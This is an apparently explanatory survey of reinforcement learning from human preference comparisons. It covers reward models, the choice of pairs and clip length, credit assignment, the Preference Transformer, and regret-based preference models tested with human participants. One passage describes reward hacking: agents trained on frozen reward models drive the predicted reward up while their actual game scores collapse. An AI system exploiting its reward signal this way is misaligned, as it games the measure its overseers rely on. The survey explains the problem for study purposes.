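- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, agents trained on simulated answers eventually came close, but learned more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never caught up.
- On the racing game Enduro, human answers led to better results than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

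On Atari games, agents trained on human answers often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task had only one run with human answers, compared with three to five runs in the other conditions, so small differences between the results from human and simulated answers mean little.

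Besides the backflip, the researchers taught a simulated two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. They made these comparisons themselves. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated answers in every test. Choosing questions at random, instead of choosing those on which the three networks disagreed, helped on some tasks. The Pong agent that played endless rallies came from the test that used only comparisons from the start of training.

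### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model fitted only to early clips is at best accurate for early behaviour, which training then changes. Suppose the cup robot moves slowly in all the early clips and never spills anything. People prefer the clips with more progress, so the model gives higher rewards to faster movement. The robot learns to run and spills the drink. Because no comparison included a spill, the model hasn't learned to lower the reward for spilling, and the robot keeps running.

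Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, and a prediction can be high because it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are all equally good, and the errors in their predicted rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward is overrated by about 3.2 on average. A policy that searches through more behaviours will tend to find larger errors.

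New comparisons can correct this. Once the robot starts to run, the viewer sees a clip with a spill next to a careful one and picks the careful one. That choice lowers the reward for every step in the clip with the spill. The allowance for random answers slows the correction, because a surprising but correct answer has the same weak effect as a careless one, so several such answers may be needed.

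Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons before training and the rest at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

The clearest demonstration comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them made by a program that knew the true score. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed.

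The comparisons used to train these reward models had probably corrected only the errors that the original agent ran into, and the new agent found others. A shortage of data is not an obvious explanation, since the comparisons were collected throughout a successful run. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Even with regular updates, though, scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the answers were wrong.

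Fresh comparisons also can't help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone because random play almost never reaches a reward. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the agents to imitate a skilled player's demonstrations. On Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 without them.

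Some researchers work with a fixed set of comparisons because new ones are expensive. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to label every step in a collection of recorded behaviour, and then trains a policy on the recordings. The policy doesn't act during training, so it can't reach new situations that the reward model would have to score. But nobody sees and corrects the finished policy's behaviour.

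### Which pairs to ask about

Viewers can judge only a small share of the possible pairs, so it seems sensible to pick informative ones. A predicted probability of 50% is not enough to identify them. Suppose three networks all predict 50% for one pair, but predict 10%, 50% and 90% for another, so the average is 50% for both. The networks may agree on the first pair because the two clips are equally good. At least two of them must be wrong about the second pair, and the viewer's answer will help show which.

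Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same method but dropped it because it did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed down the reward model's updates. It may have done no better partly because disagreement can be high for strange clips that have little to do with good behaviour.

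In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose pairs that combine a high predicted reward with high uncertainty about it. Their agent also plans its actions partly to reach situations where its predictions are uncertain. They tested it on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and measured the success rate averaged over training.

| System | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
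| Full system | 76.1% |
| Without its method of choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| Without any use of uncertainty | 62.6% |

The benefit of choosing pairs this way varied widely. Success rose from 11.2% to 36.4% on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, but only from 68.9% to 70.7% on opening a door. All the answers came from a program that compared true rewards. Unlike a person, such a program can judge two similar clips as easily as two very different ones. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that experts find similar runs hard to compare and make mistakes on them, and their own method favoured pairs that clearly differed. The gains that Nabail and colleagues report might therefore be smaller with human viewers.

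### How long a clip should be

Viewers of very short clips spend most of their time working out what is going on. Christiano and colleagues found that, for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and they tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

A longer clip provides more context but spreads one answer over more steps. With 25-step clips, each answer covers 50 steps. Yuan and colleagues trained one of the reward models in their comparison on 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments, so each answer covered 400 steps. With longer clips, separating good steps from bad ones depends more on the network and on overlap between clips.

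Learned rewards may not always need to be precise on short clips. In Ibarz and colleagues' Q*bert experiment, rewards learned from people didn't reliably reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two during a 25-step clip, but over 1,000 steps the total learned reward matched the total true reward well.

### Pairs or ranked lists

A viewer can also rank several clips at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices: the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three segments with partial returns R₁, R₂ and R₃, the probability of ranking them in that order is

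e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂ + e^R₃) × e^R₂ / (e^R₂ + e^R₃)

If three segments have partial returns of 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32. With two segments, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs and fit the ordinary model. A list of three gives three pairs, a list of four gives six and a list of five gives ten. Splitting treats these pairs as independent answers, which they are not. Three separate answers about three clips have eight possible results, two of them circular, but a ranking allows only the six that aren't circular.

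*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches on three Meta-World tasks. It ranks single images instead of segments, so each sum has only one term. All the labels come from GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images. The table shows the success rate at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The last row is an oracle baseline that doesn't depend on the AI model's labels.

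| Labels | Calls to the AI model per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Lists of 3, kept whole | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of 3, split into pairs | 728 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Lists of 4, kept whole | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of 4, split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
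| Lists of 5, kept whole | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of 5, split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Oracle baseline | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Keeping the lists whole had no reliable advantage over splitting them. The largest difference in favour of whole lists, 26% against 7% for pressing a button with lists of five, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each setting had only five runs, so the averages are also very uncertain, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points.

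Lists could still save money, since one call to the AI model returns a whole ranking. With a single list of three per round, a run needed only 182 calls. But success at opening the drawer fell to 49% with whole lists and 55% with split ones, and some runs failed completely.

### Who gives the answers

Many experiments in this field replace the human with a program that compares the true partial returns, which makes the experiments easy to repeat and their results easy to measure. But the program is built to follow the additive model, so these experiments can't show whether people judge clips by their partial return. The program also makes no mistakes unless the researchers add them, so regularisation and rescaling have to keep the rewards at a reasonable size, as with an answer that wins every comparison.

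People's answers can differ from the true reward for reasons other than carelessness. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, human labellers penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. They meant to encourage the agent, but the movement itself became rewarding, which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

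AI models that interpret images don't get tired, but they have other weaknesses. For *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the researchers had to choose camera angles carefully and make the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. The models they tried struggled with grasping tasks. With a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate in preliminary tests was 0% on a task that only required the arm to reach a point.

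Yuan and colleagues designed their reward model for labellers who disagree, and for some tasks they used labels from a pool of 100 people. The model contains four sub-networks, called experts, that can learn different criteria. Another part of the model sets each expert's weight for each trajectory, and the reward for a step is the weighted average of the experts' rewards. The model had the highest average score on each of three groups of simulated tasks, though no method was best on every task.

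The weights depend on the trajectory but not on who is judging it. The model can therefore apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but it predicts the same probability for two people who disagree about the same pair of clips.

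## Which steps earned the preference?

The standard loss has the same gradient with respect to the predicted reward of every step in a clip. Even unlimited comparisons of the same clips determine only the differences between their total rewards, not how to divide each total among the steps. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup, grips it, lifts it and places it on a table, and each of these actions is one step. Two reward models divide the credit differently:

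| Reward model | Reach | Grip | Lift | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If viewers compare two-step clips, both models give a total of 2 to reaching and gripping, 3 to gripping and lifting, and 2 to lifting and placing, so their predictions are identical even though the clips overlap. A clip in which the arm reaches, misses and reaches again can distinguish the models, because its total is 0 under X and 2 under Y. When viewers compare this clip with the one of reaching and gripping, the predicted probability that they pick the successful grip is 88% under X and 50% under Y.

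Overlapping clips therefore help most when the same steps occur in new combinations. If all the clips are 25-step pieces of one long recording, we can add any pattern that repeats every 25 steps to the rewards without changing the predictions, because every clip's total reward changes by the same amount. A neural network may not learn such a pattern, because it tends to give similar steps similar rewards, but rewards that include the pattern would fit the viewers' choices equally well.

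*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that learned rewards can be almost flat within a clip. In a simulated task of unplugging a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the standard model gave most steps a reward of around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues suggest that the loss stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher total, but this isn't quite right. The gradient of the loss with respect to each reward has magnitude 0.5 when the totals are equal and still 0.475 when the preferred clip leads by 0.1. A likelier reason is that a small difference spread evenly over many steps is enough to predict the choice.

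### When a step's value depends on the past

Some preferences don't fit any division of credit among visible states. Suppose an agent needs a key to get through a door, and its state is only the square it is on. In one clip it visits the key's square and then the door's, and in another it visits the same squares in the opposite order. A viewer prefers the first clip, in which the agent gets through. A Markovian reward gives each square a fixed number, so the two clips have equal totals whatever the numbers are, and the model predicts a 50% chance that the viewer prefers the first.

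The usual solution is to add "has the key" to the state, so that reaching the door with the key can earn more than reaching it without. But then the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained networks to work this out. Their networks keep a memory h, which they update at every step and use to compute the reward:

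h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t), and r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1))

The memory can represent a fact missing from the state, such as having the key, or a change in the viewer, such as a mood caused by an earlier event.

Multiple-instance learning trains models on labelled collections of items, called bags, when the items themselves have no labels. Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag, its steps as the items and its return as the label. They train a network to predict a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. A program supplied the returns, so the experiments used no human judgments or comparisons.

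In one of their five tasks, which resembles the door example, the agent gets a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone, and the state contains only the agent's position. The table shows the average squared errors on this task.

| Network | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts only the return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
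| Memory, predicts each reward and adds them | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The network that predicted only the return was the most accurate on returns. The researchers used the change in its predicted return from one step to the next as the reward for each step. These rewards were almost as inaccurate as those of the network without memory, so a model can predict the return well and still divide it badly among the steps.

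The agent also needs the memory. If it knows only its position, it can't tell whether to head for the key or the treasure, so Early and colleagues added h to the state that the agent sees.

### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, fitted history-dependent rewards to human comparisons and let some steps count more than others. They replaced the partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum:

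S(σ) = Σ w_t r_t

The reward r_t depends on the steps up to and including t. The weight w_t depends on the whole segment, because later events can change how much an earlier moment matters. Kim and colleagues computed both with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Transformers use attention, which measures how relevant each item in a sequence is to the others.

1. The network reads the states and actions in order and computes a summary of the clip so far at every step.
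2. It converts each summary into a reward r_t and two lists of numbers for the attention calculation.
3. For each step i, it compares the first list of step i with the second list of every step, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1.
4. The weight w_t is the average share that step t receives, so the weights in a segment also add up to 1.
5. The network multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results.

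Suppose a robot walks, falls and lies still in a three-step clip. If the three steps' shares are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), they average to weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With rewards of 1, −2 and −1, the clip's score is −1.2. If the other clip shows steady walking and scores 1, the model predicts that people choose it 90% of the time. With equal weights of one third, it would predict 84%. Because the fall has three times the weight of either other step, a comparison also moves its reward three times as strongly.

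When the agent trains, the network reads the latest 100 steps and supplies r_t as the reward. The agent's training doesn't use the weights.

Kim and colleagues judged the clips themselves, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset of recorded behaviour. The table shows averages over four datasets for each kind of task. For the maze and walking tasks, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. For the robot arm, the figures are success rates.

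| Rewards used in training | Ant in a maze | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |
| Markovian | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| History-dependent, equal weights | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |

The gain was large in the maze and small for the robot arm. The model in the third row also uses history, but it has an older type of network, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

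Kim and colleagues also trained the models on labels from a program that added up the true rewards. With these labels, the equal-weight history-dependent model outscored the Preference Transformer 86 to 80 on walking and hopping. The program's labels often differed from people's. For example, it chose an ant that was closer to the goal but lying upside down.

In another experiment, 300 human comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips. An agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn this, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned.

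### Later attempts to divide the credit

In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) compute attention separately for states and actions before combining the two. They trained each model on 100 human comparisons per task. Agents trained on PrefMMT's rewards averaged 56 on the maze tasks, compared with 41 for the Preference Transformer and 17 for a Markovian reward. On four Meta-World robot-arm tasks, they succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 62% and 63% for the other two models. They also had higher averages than agents trained on the true reward, so a high score doesn't show that a model divides credit as the true reward does.

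Gao and colleagues computed the weights from one recorded expert demonstration rather than from the comparisons. They measured the distance d_t from each step in a clip to the most similar step in the demonstration, and made the step's weight proportional to e^(−d_t/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the expert's. With 200 comparisons per task, this method succeeded 69% of the time on average over eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 42% for the standard model and 39% for the Preference Transformer, neither of which used a demonstration. Other methods that used a demonstration, for instance by having the agent imitate it first, averaged 45% at most, so the weights probably account for much of the gain.

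In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) first estimate each step's advantage by fitting the sums of these estimates over clips to the comparisons. They then train the policy to imitate the recorded clips, without dividing credit among the steps. Every action in a clip gets the same weight, proportional to e^(A/λ), where A is the sum of the clip's estimated advantages and λ controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, an action in a clip with A = 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an action in a clip with A = 0.

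On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 simulated comparisons each, this method succeeded 78% of the time. When the researchers weighted each action by its own number instead, success fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the network. The Preference Transformer reached 73.5%. Taranovic and colleagues also collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. With those comparisons, the simpler version of their method did better than the Preference Transformer at opening a door, 86% to 77%, and about the same at pressing a button, 56% to 55%.

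The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a clip were probably of similar quality. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that if a clip contained one excellent action and one terrible one, the method would imitate both equally. Their results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because dividing credit among the steps can help when there is separate evidence about them, but learning how to divide it from comparisons alone may be worse than not dividing it at all.

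### Answers and conversations

A chatbot's answer is also a trajectory. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Because the state includes all the earlier words, a reward can depend on them without extra memory. But a labeller still gives only one judgment on an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long.

Suppose an otherwise good answer recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and the reward model scores it −0.8. The simplest method assigns the whole −0.8 to the last token and zero to the others. Another divides the score among the tokens using weights, for example from attention. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies token weights to direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

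A third method scores the answer after each part and credits that part with the change in score. If the scores after four parts are 0.5, 1.5, −1.0 and −0.8, the parts receive 0.5, 1.0, −2.5 and 0.2. The only drop comes from the third part, which contains the dose. However, a reward model trained only on finished answers may score unfinished ones inaccurately. Early and colleagues' return-only network had a similar weakness.

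If the token rewards always add up to the finished answer's score, dividing the score differently doesn't change which policy has the highest average return. It only affects how easily the algorithm learns which tokens to change. For robots, the division can change which policy is best, because researchers apply the learned step rewards to behaviour that nobody has compared. Under model Y above, a robot could collect rewards by repeatedly reaching for the cup without gripping it.

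In a conversation, the natural unit is a turn, or one chatbot message. MIT Media Lab's *Improving Dialogue Agents (LLMs) with Multimodal Feedback* describes a method called GELI, which divides a single score given by the user at the end of a session into rewards for each turn, guided by signals people naturally give during the conversation. Human studies on two large datasets found consistent improvements on various measures of conversation quality. Like Gao and colleagues' demonstration, the signals add information about individual steps that the overall label lacks.

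When a task has a clear outcome, researchers can directly test how much a stretch of turns mattered. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge proposes a stretch that may have been decisive. The method then compares the agent's success rate when it continues from just before the stretch with its success rate from just after. If two of eight attempts succeed from before the stretch and six of eight from after, the stretch appears to have raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 22 points. The judge's opinion affects which turns the method tests but not how much credit they get.

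This approach requires an environment that can restart in the middle of an episode. It also measures task success rather than human preference. Applying it to preferences would require someone to judge the outcome of every continuation.

### Do the weights show what people attended to?

Kim and colleagues show examples in which the weights rise sharply when the ant turns towards the goal or flips over. Zhao and colleagues show similar rises when a robot arm reaches for a window handle. A viewer might plausibly notice these moments, but a few plots don't establish that viewers based their choices on them.

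The weights and rewards also need cautious interpretation because the comparisons constrain only the sum of the products w_t r_t, not each factor separately. In the example of the fall, a weight of 0.6 and a reward of −2 contribute −1.2, as would a weight of 0.3 and a reward of −4. But the agent would receive a penalty of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The network could even predict people's choices just as well with nearly all the weight on the final step, because its summary at that step covers the entire clip. The weights would then not show which moment mattered.

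A step can also predict a choice without causing it. If a stumble usually comes before a fall, the network may give the stumble a high weight even though viewers react only to the fall. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes its weights from a network that predicts the next state, so these weights measure what helps predict the environment, not what viewers noticed.

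Researchers can ask people which steps earned their preference. In *Tell me why* (2024), people choose between two trajectories and mark the steps they consider essential to their choice. The reward model learns from both the choices and the marks. People may be mistaken about their own reasons, but their marks are more direct evidence than attention weights. To test the weights fairly, researchers would have to train a model on the choices alone and then compare its attention weights with the marks.

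Another way is to change a step and see whether the preference changes. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to identify the smallest change that would make a preferred trajectory less attractive, then trains the reward model to give different rewards at the edited steps and consistent rewards elsewhere. The paper reports that the learned rewards matched the true rewards more closely, but AI models rather than people supplied the preferences. Researchers could test human viewers by showing them the original clip and the edited one against the same alternative. If people reliably changed their choice, the edited step must have mattered to them, whatever weight the network gave it.

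## Do people choose the stretch of behaviour with more reward in it?

Most methods for dividing credit assume that a viewer's choice depends on the rewards inside the two clips. But viewers can also see where the agent started and ended. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each clip half the time.

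In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar pair of clips to argue that this prediction is wrong. They propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, and test this idea on human viewers.

### Three ways to score a clip

The alternatives to partial return use state values. The value V*(s) of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The robot's state is worth −5 at the start of both clips, −3 after two steps towards the goal and −7 after two steps away. Q*(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The three quantities are

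partial return = Σ r_t

change in expected return = Σ r_t + V*(end) − V*(start)

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Each term of the regret is the negated advantage, the expected reward lost by taking an action instead of the best one. The corresponding preference models use these quantities as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret because less regret is better.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
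|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −2 − 7 + 5 = −4 | 4 |

Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes one step and needs another to undo it. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the steps towards the goal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.98.

In this example, the change in expected return is the negative of the regret, as it is whenever actions have predictable results. Each action then earns a known reward and leads to a known next state, so Q*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V*(s_(t+1)), and the regret of one step is V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_(t+1)). When we add up the steps, the values between the start and the end cancel out, leaving a total regret of V*(start) − Σ r_t − V*(end).

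Partial return also gives the same predictions if, in addition, both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start values are then equal and the end values are zero. Two finished chatbot answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters mainly for robots, games and longer conversations. It matters most when rewards come late. If a chess program gets a reward only for the result of the game, every clip that stops before the last move has a partial return of zero, even if the program blunders away its queen.

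Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. Suppose also that the speeding car can no longer stop by the end of its clip, and that a scrape was the best result still possible for the other car. The partial returns are 0 for the speeding car and −5 for the scraped one, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose the speeding car 99% of the time. The regrets are 100 and 0, so the regret model predicts that they almost always choose the scraped car.

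### Good decisions and good luck

Regret and the change in expected return can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of winning 100. A buyer loses 0.9 on average, so it is best not to buy, and the state before the decision is worth 0.

| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
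| Buys one and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Buys one, wins and collects the prize | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys one and wins, but the clip ends before the payment | −1 | 99 | 0.9 |

The regret is the same for all three purchases because it depends on a ticket's average result, not on the draw. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the clip without a purchase over the clip with a winning ticket 71% of the time. The change in expected return includes the luck of the draw, so it is far higher for the winning ticket. Partial return includes luck only if the reward arrives before the clip ends.

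Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions and how researchers ask the question. The two kinds of judgment provide different information. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

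### The delivery van study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game. The player drives a delivery van around a grid, and the rewards are amounts of money. The player earns $50 for reaching the destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares contain a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1.

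After driving the van, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips from a 10-by-10 map. Most clips showed three moves. The researchers then removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which predicted people's choices better. The table shows each model's average loss on comparisons not used to fit it. It also shows the equivalent probability, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made.

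| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. Some loss is unavoidable, because participants could call two clips equally good, and every model has a loss of at least 0.693 on such a pair. The researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary clips. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

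A further test grouped together pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. In the two groups large enough to test, people tended to choose the clip with the better change in state value, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). If people judged only by partial return, state values should not have affected their choices within a group.

The model with separate weights matches the regret model if the weights on start value, partial return and end value are −1, 1 and 1, and the partial-return model if they are 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. This suggests that people gave nearly as much weight to where the van ended up as to the money it made along the way, but only about half as much weight to where it started as the regret model does.

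This may explain why a viewer would probably prefer the clip of the cup robot going from square 3 to the table over the clip of it going from square 1 to square 3. Both regrets are zero, so the regret model predicts an even split. The partial returns are 8 and −2, so the partial-return model predicts that viewers almost always choose the clip that ends at the table. If the weights from the van study also applied to the cup robot, viewers would choose that clip about 62% of the time.

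### Learning rewards from regret

It is harder to learn a reward with the regret model because regret depends on state values, which change every time the learned reward changes. Solving the whole task again after every update would be slow, so Knox and colleagues used an approximation:

1. They prepared 70 policies in advance, each of them the best policy for some randomly chosen reward. They left out any policy that was best under the true reward, since nobody would have it in practice.
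2. For every square on the map, they calculated how much of each feature each policy would go on to collect, such as the number of brick squares it would cross. Researchers call these totals successor features.
3. To find a policy's value under a new reward, they multiplied each total by the reward for that feature and added the results. For example, a policy that crosses four ordinary squares and then reaches the destination is worth four times the reward for an ordinary square, plus the reward for arriving.
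4. They approximated V* by the value of the best policy in the collection, and Q* in the same way.

The researchers then used both models to learn rewards from the human comparisons, found the best policy for each learned reward, and measured how much money that policy actually made. With 181 or more comparisons, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With random subsets of about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model did so more often than the other model, so its practical advantage in this task was that it needed fewer comparisons.

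The partial-return model also needed comparisons that included clips that ended early. After the first round of data collection, with 1,437 comparisons, the policy learned with the regret model scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random driving, while the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7. In that round, the van made the same number of moves before the episode ended in both clips of a pair, so adding a constant to every reward would not have changed the partial-return predictions. The researchers ran a second round to help the partial-return model, and it recovered once the data included clips that ended early.

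The regret model is the riskier assumption if people don't judge by regret. In simulations, researchers got worse results when they used the regret model to learn rewards from partial-return choices than when they used the partial-return model to learn rewards from regret-based choices.

### What the judge expects to happen next

Regret and the change in expected return both assume that the agent will act as well as possible after the clip ends. A viewer who has watched a robot fall over all morning may expect it to fall again, and a viewer can also be wrong about the task itself. In 2024, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a model that allows for this, based on the bootstrapped return. "Bootstrapping" here means using an estimate of future reward in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. The judge's own estimate replaces the true value of the final state:

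bootstrapped return = Σ r_t + V_judge(end)

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the model is closely related to the change in expected return but doesn't assume that the values come from the best policy or that the judge knows how the environment works.

For example, suppose a viewer wrongly believes that a locked door blocks the short route for the robot that starts five steps from its goal. The viewer thinks the robot must take another route, which is seven steps long from where the clip of steps away ends. From the end of the other clip, the viewer expects the robot to need eleven steps, because it would first have to walk back four. The bootstrapped returns are −2 − 7 = −9 for the steps away and −2 − 11 = −13 for the steps towards the goal. The model predicts that this viewer chooses the steps away 98% of the time, the reverse of the regret model's prediction.

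A system that used the regret model with the true layout could explain this choice only by changing the reward, for instance by learning that the viewer dislikes the goal. A system that allowed for the viewer's beliefs could keep the correct reward and attribute the choice to the mistake about the door. But it would then have to learn or measure what the viewer expects as well as what the viewer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this model for future work, so their experiments don't show whether it predicts people's choices better than the regret model does.

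### Changing the judges instead of the model

Researchers can also choose a preference model first and then encourage people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, mostly with the delivery van game:

- **Displaying numbers.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it. The researchers didn't tell them to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback on their answers.
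- **Rewording the question.** Participants in the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version for regret asked which reflected better decision-making.

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model scores higher. The last column shows whether the model's predicted probabilities fitted the influenced group's choices significantly better than the control group's.

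| Method | Target model | People, influenced and control | Match in control group | Match in influenced group | Significantly better fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying numbers | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Displaying numbers | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
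| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
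| Rewording, game with chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

The control groups chose without encouragement. In all four experiments that compared the two models, regret matched their choices more often than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test for the displayed numbers, where the groups saw different pairs of clips, and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests elsewhere, where the groups judged the same pairs. Both tests compared individual answers, but each group had only nine or ten people, who each gave dozens of answers. Answers from the same person are probably more alike than answers from different people, which would make the p-values too small.

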